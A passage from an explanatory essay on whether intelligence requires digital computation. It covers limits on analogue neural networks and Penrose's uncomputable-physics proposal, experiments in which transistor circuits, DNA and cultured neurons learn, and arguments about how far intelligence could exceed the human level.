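3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375.

To read the first bit, we multiply the number by 4, which gives 3.4375. The whole part is 3, so the first bit is 1. We then remove the 3 and multiply the remaining 0.4375 by 4, which gives 1.75. The whole part is 1, so the second bit is 0. Multiplying the remaining 0.75 by 4 gives 3, so the third bit is 1.

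Because the code never uses the digits 0 and 2, there are gaps between the numbers that represent different strings, and a small enough error does no harm. But each multiplication makes the error four times as large, so reading n bits requires a weight accurate to about 4⁻ⁿ.

| Bits to read | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 1 part in 1,000 |
| 10 | about 1 part in a million |
| 20 | about 1 part in a trillion |
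| 64 | about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ |

With noise of one part in a thousand, a network could read only about five bits from the weight. Cutting the noise a thousandfold would add about five more. If an engineer stored the weight as one volt on a one-picofarad capacitor, a device that holds electric charge, it would hold about six million electrons. Charge can change only by whole electrons, so even perfect control of it would allow only about eleven bits. A more efficient code would at best double these numbers.

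An ordinary computer can store a weight with eleven bits of precision, or eleven billion. A weight can let a neural network compute more than a Turing machine only if infinitely many of the weight's digits affect the result.

Siegelmann and Sontag replied to this sort of worry by comparing the weights to physical constants. The stiffness of a spring affects how it moves, even if nobody can measure the stiffness exactly. But they conceded that replacing such constants with fractions would give the same qualitative behaviour over any finite time, and that only the long-term behaviour depends on the exact values. Since people think for a finite time, fractions seem to be enough for most of what a theory of the brain would need.

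Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014) found the same extra power in networks whose connections change over time, as those in brains do. However, they put no constraints on how the connections change, so an uncomputable pattern of changes could supply the information that would otherwise have to come from an uncomputable weight.

### What noise does to these networks

Maass and Orponen also proved a general result about noise in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*. If random disturbances shift a machine's continuous values at each step, even arbitrarily small noise reduces its power to that of a finite automaton. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no tape, so it is much weaker than a Turing machine.

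In *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions cannot recognize arbitrary regular languages*, Maass and Sontag found that some common kinds of noise are even more damaging. Gaussian noise follows a bell curve, so large disturbances are rare but always possible. Maass and Sontag showed that a network with loops and this kind of noise cannot even reliably tell whether a string began with a 0, if the string can be any length. At every step there is some chance that a disturbance will wipe out the network's memory of the first symbol, so over a long enough string that memory will almost certainly be lost.

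These theorems undermine the claim that a realistic network could exceed a Turing machine by using unlimited precision. They don't show that brains or noisy machines have poor memories, because they concern inputs of unlimited length. A noisy machine might store information for many years before it fails. A laptop's memory is also limited, and noise would eventually corrupt it.

Siegelmann and Sontag said that their networks could tolerate small enough errors, but the permitted error shrinks as the network has to read more bits. Jacobson and colleagues measured two fluctuations in rat neurons, and even the smaller is about one part in 500 of a full nerve impulse. Noise of that size would leave between four and five readable bits in the base-4 code.

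### Penrose and Hameroff's proposal

Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, suggest that the uncomputable process happens in microtubules, protein tubes that help cells keep their shape and transport materials. Their proposal does not depend on storing infinitely many digits.

In quantum theory, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, such as being here and being there. Measuring it gives only one result, which the standard theory treats as random. Penrose thinks that gravity makes superpositions collapse into a single state even when nobody measures them. He expects a superposition to collapse sooner when the arrangements of mass in it differ more. He also suggests that the outcome is neither random nor computable. According to the proposal, microtubules sustain superpositions long enough to collapse in this way, and the collapses affect when neurons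 fire.

Quantum superpositions are unlikely to last long in a warm, wet brain, because surrounding molecules quickly disturb them. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in microtubules would last only about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas neurons take about 10⁻³ seconds to fire. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions and estimated 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, adding that other features of the cell might extend this further.

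Some evidence connects microtubules with consciousness. In 2024 a team at Wellesley College reported that rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic if they had first received a drug that stabilises microtubules. This suggests that the anaesthetic may act partly on microtubules. The result is much weaker evidence that microtubules sustain superpositions, because a drug can affect a protein in many ways that don't involve them.

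Physicists have also tested the idea that gravity causes collapse. In 2020, researchers working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy reported finding less of the faint radiation from such collapses than the simplest version of the theory predicts. Penrose does not think his version predicts this radiation, so the result doesn't refute it.

None of these experiments tests whether the process is uncomputable, and it is hard to see how any experiment could test this directly. Every experiment produces a finite list of results, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it. The evidence would have to come from a well-tested physical theory that implied uncomputable behaviour, and Penrose does not yet have one. Putnam notes that Penrose admits he cannot say how his ideas would lead to a description of a physically possible brain that did something uncomputable. Chalmers thinks that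 readers who reject the argument from Gödel have little reason to believe that physics is uncomputable.

In 2025 the physicist Mir Faizal and three colleagues tried to derive uncomputable physics from logic alone. They used Gödel's theorem and related results to argue that no set of rules could completely describe reality, and that the universe therefore cannot be a computer simulation. Their conclusion doesn't follow, because a computer can run a simulation without being able to prove everything about it. For example, it can run a program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1, even if it can't prove that the search will never succeed.

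### If brains do use an uncomputable process

The evidence that brains use uncomputable physics is weak. Elwes ranks such physics as the least likely way for the mind to be uncomputable, less likely even than a metaphysical ingredient, although he calls the brain an obvious place to look for it.

If he is wrong and brains do rely on such a process, no digital simulation of a brain could include it, and digital AI may fail to match people. But it could still succeed, because a program can achieve a goal in a different way from a brain, as Deep Blue did in chess. A digital computer would be unable to match people only if people used the process to achieve goals that no program could achieve, even approximately. The argument from Gödel was meant to provide an example of such a goal, but it failed.

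An uncomputable process would also have to be useful. A weight chosen at random would almost certainly have uncomputable digits, but they wouldn't help answer any question anyone wanted to ask. If our brains do use an uncomputable process that gives useful answers, that process is part of nature, and nothing in the arguments above rules out an artefact that uses it too, as Penrose accepts.

Such an artefact might be mostly digital. Turing imagined a computing machine with an added "oracle", a component that gives correct answers to a fixed class of questions that no program can answer. If engineers could build an oracle using the brain's uncomputable process, they could connect it to an ordinary computer that did everything else.

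## Learning machines built without a digital processor

Nobody has built an oracle, but researchers have built learning machines in which light, voltages, DNA or living neurons do work that a program would normally do. Most of these machines are non-computational only in the weakest sense, that they are not digital. Nearly all of them also have a digital computer attached. If that computer works out every adjustment, the material only carries out what a program has learned, whereas a material that adjusts itself can learn without a digital processor.

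### Analogue forerunners

The English psychiatrist Ross Ashby finished his homeostat in 1948. Each of its four units had a magnet on a pivot and sent the other units a current that depended on how far the magnet had swung. If a magnet swung too far, a switch gave its unit a new random setting. The switches kept turning until all four magnets settled near the middle. Each switch had 25 positions, which allowed 390,625 combinations. If Ashby reversed a connection, the machine would usually find a new stable combination by trial and error. However, it kept no record of combinations that had worked, so it had to search again after each disturbance.

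At about the same time, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built robot "tortoises" with only two valves, a light sensor and a touch switch. They steered towards moderate light, backed away from obstacles and returned to a lit hutch when their batteries ran low. Their behaviour looked purposeful, but they didn't learn, because their wiring never changed. Walter later built a separate circuit that could learn to respond to a whistle.

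The Mark I Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated in 1960, was closer to a modern neural network. It viewed simple shapes and letters through a grid of 400 light sensors. Rosenblatt had first tested the idea on an IBM digital computer, but the Mark I stored its weights as the positions of dials, which electric motors turned when the machine gave a wrong answer.

### Light, a metal plate and a transistor

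In *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021), Wright, Onodera and colleagues replaced the layers of a neural network with physical processes. An ordinary network passes numbers through a series of layers, and training adjusts how each layer transforms them. Wright and colleagues reasoned that a physical process also transforms its input, often in a way that an experimenter can adjust.

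Their first machine used laser light to recognise spoken vowels. Each vowel arrived as 12 numbers describing the main frequencies in a recording. A device encoded these numbers in a very short infrared pulse by making some of its frequencies brighter and others dimmer, and encoded the adjustable settings in another part of the pulse. The pulse then passed through a crystal that mixed its frequencies and gave out ultraviolet light. A computer measured this light, rescaled the result and sent it through the crystal again with different settings, for five passes in all. The brightest of seven bands in the final spectrum gave the answer. The machine identified 93% of the test vowels correctly.

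Wright and colleagues trained the system with backpropagation, the standard method for neural networks, which works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each setting would affect the error. This calculation requires equations for every layer, so they made a digital model of the crystal. For each example, the real crystal produced an answer, and the computer measured the error and used the model to estimate which way to change the roughly 250 settings of the light.

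They also tried training the model alone and then copying its settings to the real crystal. Although the model was very accurate, the crystal then identified at most about 40% of the vowels, because small differences between the two grew from layer to layer. The settings suited the model but failed on a slightly different device, and they could fail in the same way on a second crystal. The result is therefore not evidence that the crystal does something no digital computer can reproduce.

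Wright and colleagues then trained three machines to recognise handwritten digits. In one, a changing force shook a suspended metal plate, and a microphone recorded the vibrations. The force encoded the 784 pixels of an image one after another. After three passes through the plate, the machine was right 87% of the time. When they left out the plate but kept the digital rescaling, accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. The plate therefore accounted for most of the accuracy, though 87% is only about as good as the simplest kind of classifier. A circuit built around a transistor reached 93%. A hybrid of laser light and digital calculation reached 97%, compared with about 90% for the digital part alone.

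In all these machines, the material helped produce the answer, but a digital computer did the learning. Later researchers have tried to move more of the training into the hardware. *Training all-mechanical neural networks for task learning through in situ backpropagation* (2024) applies backpropagation to purely mechanical networks, and *Training deep physical neural networks with local physical information bottleneck* (2026) studies training that relies on local information.

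A language model can also run partly on light. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter reported that its photonic processor had run BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, almost as accurately as digital hardware. The light did the multiplication and addition that make up most of the model's computation, and electronic circuits did the rest. The result is good evidence that a language model can do much of its arithmetic without digital logic, but it does not show a material learning, because digital computers had already trained the model.

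### A circuit that adjusts itself

Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues built a circuit that does its own learning (*Machine Learning Without a Processor*, 2023). The circuit is a network of 32 transistors used as adjustable resistors. Raising the voltage on a transistor's control terminal, called the gate, lets more current through. A capacitor beside each transistor stores its gate voltage, and these 32 voltages act as the network's weights. The inputs are voltages applied at some points in the network, and the output is the voltage at another point.

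The circuit contains two copies of this network. Matching transistors in the two copies share a capacitor, so the copies always have the same weights. The learning rule, called coupled learning, compares them:

1. A supervising computer applies the same input voltages to both copies. Currents settle within about a millionth of a second, and the first copy, called "free", produces its own answer.
2. The computer supplies the correct answer, and a feedback circuit holds the output of the second copy, called "clamped", at that voltage or part of the way towards it.
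3. A small circuit between each pair of matching transistors compares the voltages across them. If the voltage is larger in the free copy, the circuit raises the shared gate voltage, so that both transistors conduct better. If it is larger in the clamped copy, the circuit lowers the gate voltage.
4. When the free copy gives the correct answer, the voltages in the two copies match and the adjustments stop.

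If V_F is the voltage across a transistor in the free copy and V_C is the voltage across its partner in the clamped copy, the gate voltage changes at a rate proportional to

V_F² − V_C².

A network with just two transistors shows how this works. Transistor A connects the input to the output, and transistor B connects the output to ground, which is at 0 V. Suppose the input is 0.43 V and the correct output is 0.31 V, the values in one of Dillavou and colleagues' demonstrations. If A and B conduct equally well at first, the free output is halfway between the input and ground, at 0.215 V. Holding the clamped output at 0.31 V gives these voltages:

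| Transistor | Voltage in free copy | Voltage in clamped copy | V_F² − V_C² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.215 V | 0.120 V | +0.032 | Conducts better |
| B | 0.215 V | 0.310 V | −0.050 | Conducts worse |

With the components that Dillavou and colleagues used, a tenth of a millisecond of learning would raise A's gate voltage by about 4 mV and lower B's by about 7 mV. Both changes move the free output towards 0.31 V, which it reaches when A conducts about 2.6 times as well as B.

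The rule works because a network of ordinary resistors settles into the voltages that dissipate the least total power as heat. A resistor with conductance K and voltage V across it dissipates KV². Forcing the output to a different voltage makes the clamped copy dissipate more, so the extra power measures the error, and it reaches zero only when the free copy's output is correct. Slightly raising one resistor's conductance changes the extra power in proportion to V_C² − V_F². The rule moves each conductance in the direction that lowers the extra power and so reduces the error. Each adjustment depends only on the voltages across one pair of transistors, so no central processor has to calculate it.

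Dillavou and colleagues tested the circuit on XOR, a task in which the output should be 1 if two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. A linear network can't do this however large it is, because its outputs for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) must add up to the same total as its outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0), while XOR requires totals of 0 and 2. An earlier version of the circuit was linear, so it couldn't learn XOR. The new circuit can, because how well its transistors conduct also depends on the voltages at their ends, which makes it nonlinear. The computer applied the four cases to the circuit in random order, a tenth of a millisecond at a time, and the circuit had learned XOR after about five seconds.

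In another test, the circuit learned in four seconds to fit a bent line to eight points. It first corrected the line's average height, then its slope and finally its curve. Dillavou and colleagues tried 29 such tasks in all, and the circuit generally followed the same order. Neural networks on digital computers also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

The circuit's stored voltages drift over time, so it slowly loses what it has learned, and small imperfections in the adjusting circuits keep the error from reaching zero. But these imperfections do not build up from layer to layer the way errors did in Wright and colleagues' model of their crystal, because training the circuit requires no model of it. Dillavou and colleagues think standard manufacturing could fit about ten million of the elements into ten square millimetres. Nobody knows what a network of that size could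 learn, or which pattern of connections would suit it.

The digital computer supplied the examples and correct answers, measured the output, and switched learning on and off. In principle, a timer and a bank of switches could have done the teaching, so the title *Machine Learning Without a Processor* is accurate. Dillavou and colleagues suggest that large versions could learn on scales that are impossible to study "in silico", but this claim concerns speed and size. Their equations describe the circuit well, and a laptop could simulate all 32 elements.

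Other researchers are applying similar ideas to mechanical structures, as in *Metamaterials that learn to change shape* (2025).

### DNA that learns in a test tube

A neural network can also consist of molecules floating in water. Two strands of DNA bind if their sequences match. If part of one strand is unpaired, a third strand can attach there and gradually push the original partner off. The freed strand can then do the same to another pair. Chemists can choose sequences that make these reactions add up signals and compare the totals.

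In 2018 Kevin Cherry and Lulu Qian, of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), used this method to recognise handwritten digits. Each digit was a pattern of 100 pixels, and each pixel had its own type of DNA strand, which was present only if the pixel was dark. The reactions measured how well the pattern matched each remembered digit, and the totals cancelled each other out until only the largest remained. According to innovations report's *Test tube artificial neural network recognizes 'molecular handwriting'*, the network correctly identified all 36 handwritten 6s and 7s that Cherry tested. A larger version could sort patterns into nine categories. *Lipid vesicle-based molecular robots*, a review of molecular machines, reports that another group later built a DNA network that sorted 144-bit patterns into 32 categories.

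These early DNA networks did not learn by themselves. An electronic computer calculated the weights, and chemists then mixed DNA in the right amounts. In *Supervised learning in DNA neural networks*, Cherry and Qian (2025) built a network that learned in the test tube from molecules representing example patterns and their correct categories. The network stores what it has learned as concentrations of DNA, then uses them to classify new patterns in the same tube (Huang and Noh, 2025, *DNA Circuits That Learn*).

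A four-pixel version shows the principle. Suppose that examples of one digit leave 3, 2, 0 and 1 units of memory DNA for the four pixels, and examples of another leave 0, 1, 3 and 2. If only the first two pixels of a new pattern are dark, the pattern scores 3 + 2 = 5 for the first digit and 0 + 1 = 1 for the second, so the network classifies it as the first.

The real network had 100 pixels and about 1,200 different pieces of DNA, according to *A profile in courage*, an essay on the work. Cherry and Qian showed that the same set of molecules could learn to classify different sets of patterns, depending on the examples it received. This is better evidence of learning than the 2018 result, because the molecules did not contain the answers at the start.

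Researchers had changed a DNA network's weights by chemistry before Cherry and Qian did. In 2019, *Enzymatic Weight Update Algorithm for DNA-Based Molecular Learning* described an experiment that used enzymes to train DNA on images of a 6 and a 7. Cherry and Qian's network needs no enzymes and does everything in one tube, but people still have to prepare the examples, add them in the right order and measure the output with an instrument. Caltech's *DNA-based neural network learns from examples to solve problems* suggests that such networks might one day lead to medicines that adapt to infections, or bandages that respond to a patient's skin. Those uses would rely on DNA's ability to react directly with other molecules, which a laptop cannot do.

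### Neurons playing Pong

Living neurons in a dish can change their activity, as expected of cells that learn in animals. Getting them to learn a task chosen by an experimenter is harder. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes earlier attempts in which cultured neurons controlled a simulated animal, robots, and the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft.

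In the best-known experiment, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*) grew a layer of neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected it to a simplified version of Pong, the arcade game in which a paddle hits a ball. Some cultures came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. Kagan and Kitchen worked for Cortical Labs, an Australian company that develops devices containing living neurons.

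Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the neurons. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 per second, indicated its distance. Software counted the nerve impulses in other areas of the chip and moved the paddle up or down according to which areas were more active. The neurons received a short, regular burst of pulses after a hit and random pulses for four seconds after a miss.

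This choice of feedback came from active inference, a theory that explains behaviour through prediction. According to the theory, neurons should tend to avoid unpredictable input, so random pulses after each miss should lead to fewer misses. Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the other 15. Over 239 sessions, both mouse and human neurons hit the ball more times in a row in the later period. This improvement did not occur when the chip held only nutrient fluid, when living cultures moved the paddle without receiving information about the ball, or when random numbers moved the paddle.

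A second experiment varied the feedback. Neurons that received both kinds of pulses improved during the session. They did not improve if a miss led to silence instead of random pulses, or if the ball bounced back and play continued. Information about the ball's position was not enough by itself. The cultures played on three separate days but did not improve significantly from one day to the next, so there is little sign that they built on what they had learned.

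The experiments are good evidence that feedback changed how the neurons behaved, but weaker evidence for active inference. A simpler possible explanation is that random pulses disrupt patterns of activity that lead to misses, while patterns that lead to hits survive. Ashby's homeostat worked in much the same way, with switches that kept changing its settings until its magnets stopped swinging too far.

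The neurons also weren't very good at Pong. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a culture played about 69 rallies in 20 minutes, or one every 17 seconds. The random pulses and pause after each miss took up about eight of those seconds, so the ball was in play for only about nine seconds per rally.

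### The dispute over sentience

Kagan and colleagues' claim that the neurons displayed intelligence and sentience caused more argument than the experiment itself. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty researchers defended the widespread negative reaction among scientists and disputed that a single layer of neurons could show "intelligent and sentient behavior".

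In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023), Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense, which the original paper defined as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They pointed out that researchers have proposed at least 71 definitions of intelligence, and suggested that papers include glossaries. They also acknowledged leaving out some relevant earlier work, citing lack of space.

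The technical definition does not imply that the neurons feel anything, but it is so broad that it arguably covers Dillavou and colleagues' circuit, which responds to voltages and adapts its internal settings. Few people would call that circuit sentient. Readers who see "sentience" in a title will think of feelings, so the critics were right to object to the word.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study* (2022), the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones called the work robust and interesting but unsurprising, because networks of neurons in the brain also adapt to input. She described the results as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses", which seems the fairest summary. By the behavioural definition of intelligence, a culture that plays one simplified game badly is even less intelligent than Deep Blue.

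### Later work with cultured neurons

Khajehnejad and colleagues, including Kagan, compared the cultures' results with those of three computer programs that learn by trial and error. Each program played 70 rallies, about as many as a culture plays in a session. The neurons achieved more hits per rally and improved more, even when the programs received only simple information about the ball's position. But after tens of thousands of rallies, all three programs overtook the neurons.

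The neurons therefore learned more from each rally, which could be useful when examples are scarce or slow to collect. But a computer can simulate thousands of rallies far more quickly than a culture can play them, so the neurons aren't necessarily better at Pong. The programs also started from nothing, whereas the neurons already had ways of changing their connections that had evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

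In the 2024 preprint *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues trained mouse brain organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells, on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart in a computer simulation. Pulses to two places in the organoid indicated the pole's angle, and activity in two other places pushed the cart left or right. An attempt ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees.

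An organoid received a burst of pulses if its average over the last five attempts fell below its average over the last 20. Under "adaptive" training, a learning program chose which neurons to stimulate, favouring pairs whose stimulation had led to improvement before. Robbins and colleagues compared this with stimulating neurons at random and with no stimulation. They counted a 15-minute cycle as proficient if the organoid exceeded a threshold based on the best 1% of results from random control.

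| Training | Proficient cycles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 21 of 92 | 22.8% |
| Random | 3 of 68 | 4.4% |
| None | 3 of 131 | 2.3% |

The published version, UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), reports a higher success rate of 46% with adaptive training, against 4.5% with random training. However, the University of California's *Organoid Training System and Methods* attributes rates above 45% to experiments that used adaptive training continuously, and gives a rate of about 23% for experiments that alternated between types of training. The fairer comparison is therefore 22.8% against 4.4%, which makes the success rate with adaptive training about five times as high, rather than ten. Even this comparison depends on only 16 organoids, so the cycles are not all independent tests.

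It is also hard to say how much of the learning took place in the tissue. The organoids' responses changed, but a digital program found which stimulation would change them usefully. Robbins and colleagues also chose which neurons would receive signals and control the cart, and tried different ones if an organoid never balanced the pole for more than ten seconds in the first cycle. The digital computer had a much larger role in the training than in Kagan and colleagues' experiment, where the feedback followed a fixed rule.

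After a 45-minute rest, the organoids' performance returned to where it had started. David Haussler, one of the project's leaders, thinks longer-lasting learning will probably require more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several brain regions. In Science News' *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game*, the neurobiologist Lena Smirnova calls short-term memory a very good step towards long-term memory. Haussler says his team wants to study the brain and its diseases, not to replace computers with brain tissue.

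An organoid can appear to perform a task without learning. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* describes an experiment that converted touch-sensor signals into electrical pulses and used organoids' responses to the pulses to identify Braille letters. The researchers say the experiment tested how well they could encode and decode the signals and did not directly test learning, since the organoids received no feedback.

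Getting better at a game isn't proof of brain-like learning either. Robbins and colleagues mention an experiment in which a hydrogel, a water-filled polymer with no living cells, also improved at Pong when researchers connected it to the game. They take this as a warning to choose controls carefully and to be cautious about apparent learning. The experiment also shows that a material doesn't need to be sophisticated to improve at Pong.

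### How much the materials did

The systems differ most in who or what worked out the adjustments.

| System | Task and result | What made the adjustments | What a digital computer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser light in a crystal | Vowels, 93% correct | A program | Trained the system, rescaled signals between passes and read the output |
| Vibrating plate | Handwritten digits, 87% | A program | The same |
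| Self-adjusting transistors | XOR, in about five seconds | The circuit | Supplied examples and answers, timed the learning and took measurements |
| DNA, 2018 | 36 of 36 handwritten 6s and 7s | A program | Worked out the weights in advance |
| DNA, 2025 | Different sets of 100-bit patterns | Chemical reactions | Helped to measure the output |
| Neurons on a chip | Pong, with longer rallies over time | The neurons | Ran the game and gave feedback by a fixed rule |
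| Brain organoids | Pole balancing, 22.8% of cycles proficient | The neurons, with a program choosing the stimulation | Ran the simulation, chose the stimulation and read the output |

The transistor circuit and the 2025 DNA network are the clearest evidence that learning does not need a digital processor. People designed both, their learning rules are well understood, and the adjustments happen in the material itself. The neurons also adjust themselves, but they could learn before anyone connected them to a chip. An organoid is a borderline example of a built system, because its tissue largely arranges itself as it grows.

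These results do not refute Newell and Simon's claim that every general intelligence must be a physical symbol system, because none of these machines is close to being generally intelligent. Each learned one narrow task at a time, with experimenters deciding what counted as success. The transistor circuit can learn a new task in seconds, but its tasks are all simple relations between a few voltages. The leading AI systems, which can write programs and hold conversations, all run on digital computers. The other materials may be behind only because they have received much less money and engineering, but nobody has shown that their learning would continue to improve on a similar scale.

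None of the experiments gives any reason to think that a material uses uncomputable physics. Ordinary programs can solve XOR, recognise digits, balance a pole and play Pong, usually much better than these machines do. If Penrose and Hameroff are right about microtubules, the neurons in Kagan and colleagues' dish contained the uncomputable process, because all neurons have microtubules. People would then already have built a device that contained the process, but they did not know how to control it and had no task that needed it.

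## Whether human intelligence is near a maximum

None of these learning machines is nearly as intelligent as a person. Anyone who expects a machine of any material to become far more intelligent than people must also assume that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. Chalmers imagines an opponent who replies that we are at "a limit point in intelligence space". Human intelligence might be a global maximum, in which case nothing could be more intelligent. Or it might be a local maximum, in which case more intelligent systems are possible but no easy path leads to them from systems like us, just as a walker on top of a small hill can't reach a mountain by only walking uphill.

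Chalmers doubts that human intelligence is near an upper limit or at a local maximum. He accepts that physics and the principles of computation may limit intelligence, but sees little reason to think that we are close to those limits. He would find it surprising if evolution had reached or nearly reached them so recently. He also thinks we are unlikely to be stuck at a local maximum, because intelligence can vary in an enormous number of ways, and a system is at a local maximum only if every small change makes it worse.

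This reasoning is slightly weaker for brains, since evolution has had millions of years to find the easy improvements. But Chalmers adds that designers can jump from one kind of design to a very different one. The engineers who replaced propellers with jets did not need every halfway design to fly, whereas evolution can only proceed through intermediate animals that survive and reproduce.

### Whether we are near the minimum for a civilisation

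The timing of human civilisation gives a more specific reason to expect that greater intelligence than ours is possible. Chimpanzees aren't intelligent enough to build a civilisation, and presumably our last common ancestor with them wasn't either. If our ancestors gradually became more intelligent and built a civilisation soon after they became able to, they had little time to evolve beyond the minimum intelligence required, so we should still be close to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls us "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", in a line listed among Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*. He thinks we filled this niche because we got there first.

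Human brains have had little time to grow since farming began about 12,000 years ago. According to *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014), our ancestors' brains tripled in size over about 2.5 million years. If brains had grown at a steady percentage rate, they would have grown by only about 0.5% since farming began.

The delay may have been longer, though. The oldest known fossils of our species are about 300,000 years old, and these people may already have been intelligent enough for farming but lacked a stable climate or a large enough population. At the same steady rate, brains would have grown by about 14% in that time, still much less than the earlier tripling. Brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence, however.

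The argument also assumes that intelligence rose gradually. If language appeared suddenly and made people much more intelligent, they could have gone well past the minimum needed to build a civilisation in a single step. It also assumes that a lack of intelligence was the main obstacle to civilisation. Intelligent octopuses, for example, might never build one because they can't light fires under water.

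Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. He thinks language and large-scale cooperation took our ancestors abruptly beyond other primates, and that culture then shaped people's behaviour, leaving natural selection nothing to act on. He concludes that no natural species will ever be smarter than we are, and that intelligent aliens would have an average IQ of around 100.

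Selection probably did not stop when culture began. The ability to digest milk as an adult, for example, spread after people started keeping cattle. Even if Miles is right, he has only explained why evolution would stop at our level, which doesn't show that a higher level is impossible. His account fits well with the view that we are near the minimum, because if evolution stopped making us more intelligent as soon as we had culture, we have roughly the intelligence that culture required.

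The larger problem with the timing argument is that humans could be near both the minimum intelligence a civilisation requires and the maximum possible. If a shelf is 2.8 metres high, the shortest person who can reach it is still one of the tallest people alive. A civilisation could similarly require nearly as much intelligence as anything can have. The timing argument shows why we shouldn't be surprised if we are well below the maximum, but we need other evidence to know how high the maximum is.

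### What limits a brain

Brains face limits that have little to do with intelligence. *Resilience of compound action potential peaks to high‐frequency firing* notes that the human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its available energy. An animal can't cut its brain's energy use when food is scarce, so according to the "expensive brain hypothesis", described in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, it can only evolve a brain that it can keep supplied with energy through such shortages. AISafety.info adds that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse.

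Signals in the brain are also slow. *Plenty of Room Above Us* gives a top speed of 75 metres per second for axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons. At that speed, a signal takes two milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres, roughly the width of a brain. Thicker axons carry signals faster but take up more space. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* explains that adding neurons increases a brain's volume more than proportionately, because the fibres connecting them must be longer.

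Hofman thinks this wiring problem is the real limit. The human brain runs on only about 15 watts, and he cites calculations that heat and energy alone would be unlikely to limit its growth until it was at least ten times its present size. He also doubts that the birth canal sets the limit, since more of a child's development can happen after birth.

Wiring is harder to avoid. If every unit in a network sends a fibre to every other, ten units need 90 fibres, but a hundred need 9,900. Real brains save space by connecting each unit to only a small share of the others. Hofman estimates that each module of the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, connects to about a thousand others, so a signal can get from any module to any other in about two steps. Even so, white matter, which is mostly long-distance fibres, takes up a larger share of larger primate brains. Its share is about 35% in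 humans, and Hofman's model predicts about half for a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres. Such a brain would be a little over twice as large as ours but have only about 1.7 times as much of everything except white matter.

Hofman expects a primate brain to reach its maximum processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of ours. Beyond that, the parts would become less well connected and the brain less efficient. He concludes that humans have "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence". That conclusion seems too strong because his own estimate leaves room for a brain more than twice as large. The estimate is uncertain because it extends trends among living primates to sizes that no primate has reached.

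Even if Hofman is right, his limit applies only to brains built on the primate plan. In Chalmers's terms, it is a local maximum. A machine would also have to trade the number of its parts against the time signals take to travel between them, but with faster signals it could be much larger before the delays became as serious.

### Why evolution has not made us smarter

A psychologist might object that these physical limits don't explain why we haven't already evolved a better memory or longer attention, if they are so useful. One answer is that more of a mental ability is not always better. People need to concentrate long enough to finish things, but not so long that they keep working on a hopeless plan. Randall, Shneerson and File found in 2005 that modafinil, a drug that promotes alertness, improved performance only among people with lower IQs.

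An improvement in one ability can damage another. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevsky, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevsky complained that he was bad at remembering faces because people's expressions kept changing, so he saw a different pattern each time. Most of us remember a few features and ignore the rest.

If evolution has balanced such benefits and drawbacks, then increasing one ability will often do more harm than good overall. This is a good reason to doubt that a pill could make healthy people much more intelligent, but a weaker reason to think that our intelligence is near a maximum, because evolution selects for reproduction rather than intelligence. A brain that needed twice as much food might have killed a hunter in a bad winter, but a modern office worker could feed the same brain with a few extra sandwiches a day.

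Engineers can also avoid some trade-offs by using separate parts for different jobs. A person with a notebook can write down every detail and remember only the general pattern. A machine could combine an exact record with a system that generalises. It would still face other trade-offs, so we shouldn't expect any machine to be the best possible at everything.

### A formula for intelligence

To say how far we are from the maximum, we would need a way to measure the intelligence of any system. The best-known attempt is Legg and Hutter's formula, the subject of *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They consider an agent that acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards. Its intelligence is

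Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π).

- π is the agent's policy, a rule that gives its next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game.
- V(μ, π) is the reward that the policy can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Later rewards normally count for less.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal Turing machine, called the reference machine.
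- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that we add up the weighted rewards over all computable environments.
- Υ(π) is the agent's total score.

The formula does not depend on what the agent is made of, so a silicon chip and a dish of neurons that followed the same policy would get the same score.

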